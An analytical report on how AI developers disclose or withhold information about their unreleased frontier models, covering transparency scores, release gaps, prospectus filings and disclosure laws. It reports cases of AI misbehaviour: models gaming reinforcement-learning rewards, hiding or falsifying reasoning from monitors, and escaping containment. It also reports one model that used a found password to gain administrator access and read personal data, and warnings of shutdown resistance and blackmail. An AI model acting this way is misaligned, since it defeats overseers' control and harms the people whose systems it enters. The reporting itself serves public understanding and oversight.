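Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives each of 13 companies a point for every item it disclosed about its main model, from a list of 100. The items cover the model itself, how people use it after release, and what went into it, such as data and computing. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't,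 including Anthropic and xAI.

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36.

The fall since 2024 looks larger than it was. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the 2025 list was new and in places harder to satisfy. The index also added four companies, all with low scores. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the drop. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies may have lost points because they stopped submitting reports.

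Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for transparency about data, computing and other inputs as the other nine. Business customers may insist on knowing where training data came from, since they could face lawsuits over it. But three of the four (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) don't compete to build the most advanced models and have less to lose by explaining their methods. The fourth, Amazon, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry.

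*2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, reviewed more than 150 documents concerning 13 organisations to assess what developers report after release. The leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The others had made limited progress on incidents, and the report's summary rates their progress on usage as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The report also found that developers increasingly share information privately, as voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage. Regulators may therefore be getting more information and the public less.

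Both projects measure disclosure about models already in use. A company could score 100 on the transparency index while hiding a much stronger model.

### Papers that companies don't publish

The scores also miss papers that researchers wrote and their employers held back. Most of what outsiders know about these papers comes from staff who complained or left. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could delay "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Researchers said the company was most reluctant to publish results that competitors could use or that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. One said the company had blocked a paper on security weaknesses in ChatGPT, which would be an example of safety research kept internal. A person close to the company denied that it blocks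 such papers.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very powerful AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economics team had left, partly because the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.

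These accounts agree, but nobody outside the companies can say how many papers they have blocked. Anthropic's promise to publish all its safety research is hard to check for the same reason. An auditor would need a list of the papers staff submitted for internal review to compare with those that were published.

### How large the release gap has been

A model's release is easier to date than a paper's suppression. The table measures each gap from the date the public learned of the model, so the true gaps are longer.

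| Model | Public learned of it | Who could use it then | Closest public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | OpenAI | Planned for months later | Several months or more |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Chosen companies | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | August 2026 | Anthropic | None planned | Open |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | About 7 weeks |
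| Claude research version | November 2026 | Anthropic | None by 24 November | Open |

Google's model also won gold at the 2025 olympiad. Within two weeks Google was selling subscribers a faster version, which reached only bronze level in Google's own tests, and it gave the full version to only a few mathematicians. OpenAI released nothing comparable that summer, so the gap between its winning model and what it sold looked larger than Google's.

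Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a restricted release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of unfixed software vulnerabilities and was too powerful to release to the public, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). The company gave access to businesses that could use the model to strengthen their defences. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, told Axios that other developers would release similar models in 6 to 18 months.

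A single number for the release gap can mislead because the gap can vary by use. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, after nine weeks. But Fable 5 passed sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes, so the gap had closed for most work but not for hacking. OpenAI similarly gave GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to trusted testers first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November it limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model had found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser.

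Governments can also delay or interrupt public access to a model. On 12 June an American export order barred foreigners from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). OpenAI then planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, which The Information called the "new normal" after the administration's clash with Anthropic. The time a model spends without public access therefore doesn't always show how much a company wanted to hide.

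OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company was shelving it because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it holds models back when it needs more time and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). It had released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The newer model isn't necessarily more capable, since OpenAI may have made it safer partly by making it weaker.

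Anthropic has been more open about one of its internal models. Its August risk report described "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company has no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Mathematics now gives outsiders a rare look at unreleased models. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is more than 150 years old. He made the proof with an unreleased version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, said they had verified it. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model, so these results are much better evidence of capability than a company's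 own test scores. But they are selected successes, and a proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much the mathematicians contributed or what the computing cost.

### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies doubted that their most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources said that the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones and had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

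The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide it or write a misleading version for the people who monitor them.

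OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied having much stronger internal models or said it would stop releasing new models.

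Mills's article is good evidence that the debate is happening, but weak evidence of how many staff hold each view. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources work at the companies, or how many think release will never be safe. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

Some people have expressed related worries under their own names. Infobae reports that 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international tools for regulating the speed of AI development. But they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and a person could sign the letter while believing that the next model is fit to sell.

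### Why Anthropic needs to release models

Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus shows how much money is at stake. The figures below come from The Indian Express (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last row is Tom's Hardware's estimate.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
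|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in early 2025 to 55% a year later, because revenue grew fourteenfold while the costs almost quadrupled. Investors initially had to pay for most of the computing, but a year later revenue from customers could cover all of it. From April to June, Anthropic made its first operating profit, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

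Those customers can leave quickly. About 80% of the revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and the company acknowledges that it must keep releasing more capable models to attract them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 and blames this partly on a period when rivals' models were better. He adds that some people blame the season, so the slowdown only suggests that better rival models hurt growth.

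Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash at the end of June, enough to pay for about seven years of computing at that year's rate without any revenue. But it has signed computing contracts that could total $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally cited by Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. It must pay for some of that capacity even if it doesn't use it. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, and at that rate the cash would last about fifteen months. Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model by a few months, but it has to keep selling good models to pay for these contracts.

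### When a model is worth more unsold

A company can sell a model and still use it for its own research, since copying software costs almost nothing. The model's usefulness inside the company therefore does not fully explain a refusal to sell it. The company must also gain from being the only user, or lack the computers to serve everyone.

Suppose a model makes research 50% faster and would earn $10 billion a year in profit if sold. If the developer keeps the model to itself for a year, its researchers do eighteen months' work while its rivals do twelve. If it sells the model to everyone, its rivals also do eighteen months' work, so the developer earns $10 billion but gives up a six-month lead. It should keep the model if it values the lead more than the money.

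The best compromise would be to sell the model to everybody except rivals, or to remove the skills that help with AI research. That is hard because much of AI research is programming, and much of Anthropic's growth has come from businesses that use Claude to write software. Another option is to sell the model's results. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a proposal to offer outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

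The commentator thezvi says that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this interpretation. In the first half of 2026, it used about two-thirds of its computing for training, research and internal work, even though it earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers and they wanted more computing than it could supply.

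This doesn't prove that Anthropic prefers using its models to selling them. Most of the research goes into models that it hopes to sell later, and the next dollar spent on serving customers might earn less than the average one. The spending figures would be more informative if Anthropic separated the cost of training new models from the cost of running finished ones for its own staff.

### Rivals, safety, theft and capacity

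A company that withholds a model usually has several reasons and may announce only the most respectable one. Each reason would lead the company to behave somewhat differently.

| Reason for holding back | Behaviour to expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals might learn from the model | Sells to banks and hospitals but not to AI developers | It publishes the methods anyway |
| The model is unsafe | Restricts its own staff's use, or removes only the dangerous functions | Staff use it freely for the same risky tasks |
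| Someone might steal the model | Delays training or tightens security, but still sells access through its own servers | It keeps refusing access after it has fixed its security |
| Too few computers | Sets high prices, usage limits and waiting lists | It has idle chips and still refuses customers who would pay |

Safety needs two entries in one row because there are two dangers. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't help much if the worry is that it will escape its developer's control. If the worry is misuse by customers, the company can withhold the model from them while its own staff go on working with it.

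OpenAI's conduct in September is consistent with a fear of losing control. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause slowed OpenAI's own research, which a company worried only about rivals would have wanted to avoid. OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation, because it was under public scrutiny for an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

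Anthropic's main worry about Mythos appears to have been misuse, because it released a similar model once it could divert dangerous cyber requests. But the same safeguards also protect Anthropic from rivals, because they divert requests that look like attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect it better, which is the best evidence that fear of theft affects development. Customers who buy access through a company's servers don't get the weights, so fear of theft is a stronger reason not to create or store a model than not to sell access to it.

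Anthropic is buying computing capacity from SpaceXAI and expects full delivery in December 2026. If it then releases models it had held back, without adding safeguards, a shortage of capacity was probably why it held them back.

A less flattering explanation for restricted releases is marketing. *Release tension*, an April 2026 article, calls exclusivity a powerful marketing tool. It reports that only one bank was on the first list of companies invited to use Mythos, and that the board of an Asian lender soon asked its chief executive how it could get access. The marketing benefit could have been a side effect. If it had been the purpose, Anthropic should have been slow to end the exclusivity, yet it released Fable 5 nine weeks later.

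The timing of a release doesn't show whether a company had held the model back out of fear of rivals or concern for safety. A company guarding its lead has less reason to withhold a model once a competitor catches up. But Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. So it might release a model after a rival's launch whichever reason it had for waiting. Records of internal use would be better evidence. If Anthropic's staff used Model 2 more and more after the company decided not to sell it, fear of losing control of the model would be a poor explanation for that decision.

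### OpenAI's training figures

Companies also disclose things that competition should lead them to hide. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay with figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was providing "a lot of transparency" and hoped the field would agree on common limits.

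OpenAI's publication of figures on its progress is evidence against the view that competition always makes companies more secretive. In the race models, rivals are more likely to accept a limit if they can see one another's progress, which might be why a company would publish such figures. OpenAI may also have hoped to discourage rivals by showing how far ahead it was. Figures on progress also reveal much less to a competitor than the methods behind it. OpenAI's commitment to openness will be more convincing if it continues to publish these figures when they show it falling behind.

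### Chinese developers and published weights

Chinese companies publish model weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their best models. The strongest models with downloadable weights are overwhelmingly Chinese and include Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). In a September 2026 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. On average, open models trailed closed ones by about four months.

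That lag puts pressure on companies that sell closed models. If one of them released nothing new for much longer than four months, its customers could download an open-weight model about as good and run it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that the two companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of these competitors. The warnings may be right, but the companies would have a commercial reason to give them even if they were wrong.

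Chinese developers are open mainly about their models' weights. DeepSeek scored 32 on the transparency index and Alibaba 26, both below average, and none of the 16 prominent open models that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. Alibaba has also kept some of its largest Qwen models closed. Outsiders can study and modify a model with published weights, but they can't easily tell how it was made or whether the developer has a better one.

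Chinese AI developers get their money from different sources. A hedge fund backs DeepSeek, Alibaba can fund its models with revenue from its online shops and cloud business, and Zhipu, which makes GLM, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. @IT reports that the Chinese government has also promoted open source in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 and its five-year plan of March 2026. A developer that doesn't depend on selling access to its best model has less to lose by releasing the weights.

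Financing is only one of several differences, though. Most of these developers are behind the frontier, so they have fewer secrets worth keeping and more need to attract users. They also face distrust abroad, where at least eight jurisdictions have restricted AI services that run on Chinese companies' servers. Businesses there can still download the weights and use them on their own machines, so publishing weights may be the best way to reach those customers. If a Chinese developer took the lead and kept publishing its best model's weights, that would suggest its funding or its government's policy mattered more than its competitive position.

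## What disclosure rules reveal, and to whom

OpenAI can stop publishing figures on its progress at any time, but the law requires some disclosures. Securities law makes a company describe its risks before it sells shares to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report on the safety of their models. The European Union regulates such models through its AI Act and has a code of practice that shows developers how to comply. The US government tests models before release if their developers agree.

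| Rule | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Models used only internally | If the developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Facts that matter to investors | The public, once the company offers it shares | Only if they matter to investors | Shareholders can sue, and the regulator can block the sale or seek penalties |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on released models, serious incidents, summaries of internal risk | The public gets the first two, and a state office gets the rest | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | Up to $1 million per violation |
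| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and a state office | Confidential quarterly summaries | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Largely exempt if never offered in Europe | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal testing | The model itself, up to 30 days before release | Federal officials | No, unless the developer is about to release them | Nothing, because testing is voluntary |

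### Anthropic's prospectus

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had sent a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. A company can keep such drafts private at first but must publish them all at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its shares began trading in November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion.

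The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 pages for the same purpose, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to keep running. Anthropic also wrote, in a draft that Reuters saw in September, that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which limits how well the company can judge their safety.

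A company can list many risks without being candid about them. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out, while adding another warning has almost no downside. The blogger thezvi thought Anthropic had played down the danger in its SEC filing, and noticed that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". An investor can't tell from this who is concerned or how likely they think a catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, had publicly put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

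The filing's specific facts are more useful. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a model to guard against theft, and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, as The Indian Express reports. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish either fact, but investors would want to know both because training delays and stricter enforcement can each reduce earnings.

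Anthropic also described how four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests lasting 10 to 34 hours. An outside testing company had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. One early model was trying to complete an impossible task when it found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

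That article calls the incidents previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had already announced in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The prospectus seems to have added detail to a partly public story. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something as merely possible when it has already happened, so Anthropic had a legal reason to describe the break-ins as well as warn of future ones. The company didn't name the victims. It reported that its own investigation had found no sign of models deliberately evading oversight, a finding that readers of the filing cannot check.

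### Plans to automate research

A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic published an amended prospectus with more about its use of Claude to build new models. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic wrote that it might reach this threshold imminently, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It based this on internal estimates and on what it expected of future models, rather than on its existing models.

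Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September. In the third quarter of 2026, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If research had sped up by the same factor, Anthropic would now do a year's work in about eight days.

The real acceleration appears to be far smaller. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The two figures have different starting dates, but that can't explain most of the gap. Engineers can produce much more code without finding out much faster which ideas work, and some experiments take a long time to run.

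Anthropic warned that the data it uses to measure its own pace arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it happened. It also told investors that it doesn't expect it to be safe to let Claude design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to keep people in charge.

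The public learned this much about internal deployment because faster research affects what the shares are worth. In a prospectus, a company must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which needn't include its training methods or the abilities of a model it has no plans to sell. The September draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. Companies can also black out some commercially sensitive terms in the contracts they file.

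### What California, New York and the EU require

SB 53 imposes its strictest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the law defines as, roughly, the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage.

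*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law treats internal deployment. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. It must also explain how the developer reviews its precautions before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

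A framework describes procedures, but the public learns about individual models from the report a developer must publish when it releases each one. An unreleased model needs no such report. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It sends these summaries every three months unless it tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them.

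Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what developers must disclose about internal deployments. One company might describe each model and what its staff use it for, while another might write only that it had assessed the risks and found them acceptable.

The revenue limit also leaves a gap, because developers with little need for customers may have less to report. A laboratory with wealthy investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model and use it only for its own research without having to give California a summary of the risks. If it began to sell the model and its revenue passed $500 million, it would have to start reporting on internal use the following year.

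Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can count as serious even if no one is hurt, for example if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary of these reports each year.

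The fines are small for the companies involved. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A company might still fear the publicity of a case. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so inventing a reassuring answer is riskier than giving a vague one.

New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026, bringing it close to SB 53. Both laws require developers to have a framework that covers internal use and to submit confidential quarterly summaries of its risks. Under the RAISE Act, developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat offenders can face higher fines.

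The European code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But the AI Act behind it is binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models before putting it on the European market. The report must explain how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office can therefore learn that a developer is also using a model on sale in Europe to help build its successor.

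However, the AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so these duties largely don't apply to a model that its developer never offers in Europe. The Act's potential fines are larger than the American ones. A 3% fine on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would be $138 million.

The laws treat Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 differently. California should receive a summary of the risks from using it internally, but the AI Office may receive nothing. The public knows about the model from Anthropic's risk report. None of these laws would apply to a model that the Pentagon trained for itself in its planned data centres, because a state can't regulate a federal agency in this way and the AI Act excludes military uses.

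### The confidential federal tests

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want to slow innovation. By the beginning of August, officials had finished a framework for testing the models and gone through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies at the White House. The framework was still confidential in September, and the White House had not indicated when that might change, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say which companies took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

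Most of what outsiders know about the framework's terms comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the meeting told her that officials hadn't clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Trump's order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, and allows the government to classify the tests behind that decision.

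The White House didn't respond to CBS News's repeated requests for comment. There is a reasonable security case for keeping the tests secret. If the questions were published, developers could train a model on them, and its score would then mean little. A detailed test of whether a model can attack a power grid might also give attackers ideas, or show foreign governments which weaknesses American officials know about.

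This argument is weaker for the framework's general terms. The leading developers, which are the ones the framework covers, have already seen it, so secrecy doesn't prevent them from keeping a model just below the threshold for review. It mainly keeps the terms from smaller companies, foreign governments and the public. Officials could publish who has to do what, and who gets early access to the models, without releasing any test questions.

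Smaller laboratories have a commercial reason to object. The framework appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, which spares their developers a review. But Nolan reports that some of these developers worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The omission also means officials don't review the Chinese open models that concern Washington most. The government also keeps a secret list of "trusted partners" that receive early access to the most powerful models, so a company may not know whether its competitors are on it.

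Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter AI rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, usually opposes heavy regulation but also objected, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI.

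The framework may briefly restrict internal deployment. During the review, the model is to stay in a secure environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees would reportedly have limited access to it. But officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. A company could therefore use a model on its own research for a year before the review began, and reviewers would never see a model the company didn't plan to launch.

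### A proposal for reporting internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, try to supply the detail that the state laws lack. They cover any model that a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data, even if the public can also use it. Otherwise a company could stop reporting on a model's role in its research once it put the model on sale.

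They propose disclosures of four kinds and suggest how to deal with developers' objections to each.

| Subject | What developers would disclose | What developers may fear | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks, differences from public models, share of computing spent running internal models | Rivals learn their strategy | Publish after a short delay, and give broad measures instead of exact amounts |
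| Usage | Types of task, how long models work without human direction, share of changes to training that experts review | Rivals copy new ways of working | Publish general descriptions and give auditors the details |
| Safeguards | Monitoring methods, attempts to defeat them, results of tests for misbehaviour | Attackers find the weak points | Publish a redacted account and send the rest through secure channels |
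| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, responses to worrying behaviour | The public sees poor management | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to the documents that accompany a new model, because internal work continues between releases. For companies that won't answer everything, they pick out four questions: what misbehaviour the company monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

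The last question shows how much a well-chosen disclosure could add. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote 90% of its code, but outsiders can't tell from this how much of that code a person checked. If experts review every change to the training process, a flawed model has fewer chances to damage its successor than if they review one change in fifty. Disclosing either review rate wouldn't help a competitor much.

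On trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues argue that companies already disclose similar information without obvious harm. OpenAI has said it used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has reported that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, and that the model made its staff about four times as productive on average. These examples show that companies can disclose something about internal use, but they are weaker evidence that companies could safely answer every question, because each company chose what to reveal.

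Charnock and colleagues also worry that disclosure could fuel a race. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing to internal AI research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. The researchers would therefore give such figures to regulators or to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. This protects the company's secrets but, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, does not help rivals hold each other to a slower pace. As a compromise, a reviewer could see the figures and tell rivals only whether the company had broken an agreed limit.

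They recognise that regulators may be unable to verify a report without seeing the models, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a misleading written report could embarrass them if it were exposed. This is optimistic, since such a report can be exposed only if somebody can compare it with the company's private records.

### When an outsider compares the two versions

From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and read other unpublished material. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News.

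Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a company founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. He said the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and publishing them might give others "a road map" for going faster. OpenAI gave similar reasons for withholding GPT-4's training methods in 2023.

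The comparison is a reason not to rely on public summaries that companies redact themselves. It doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, because a company can leave a false impression by removing the most striking facts from a report even if it has a good reason for each removal. Readers need to know whether the missing passages would change the conclusion, and a reviewer who has seen both versions can tell them without revealing what the passages contain.

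Outside review can also find problems that a written report would miss. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. It has no legal right to this access, so a company that disliked its findings could decline the next review.

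### Whistleblowers

If a company leaves a model out of its reports and doesn't invite reviewers, its employees may be the only people who can reveal the omission. SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.

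SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees in certain jobs, and many people who might notice a problem don't have one. An engineer who runs the computing cluster, for example, might see that an unreported model was using a quarter of the chips. SB 53's special protection probably wouldn't cover her, though California's general whistleblower law might if she reported a suspected breach of the law. Neither law is designed to protect employees who go to the press, as the unnamed sources who spoke to Axios about unreleased models did.

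SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and give its officers and directors a summary at least once a quarter. In Joseph and Poznansky's model, a manager avoids blame by not finding out what his staff are doing, but a director who has received a written summary can't easily claim ignorance. The rule depends on somebody making a report, however, and a researcher hiding her own pilot has no reason to make one.

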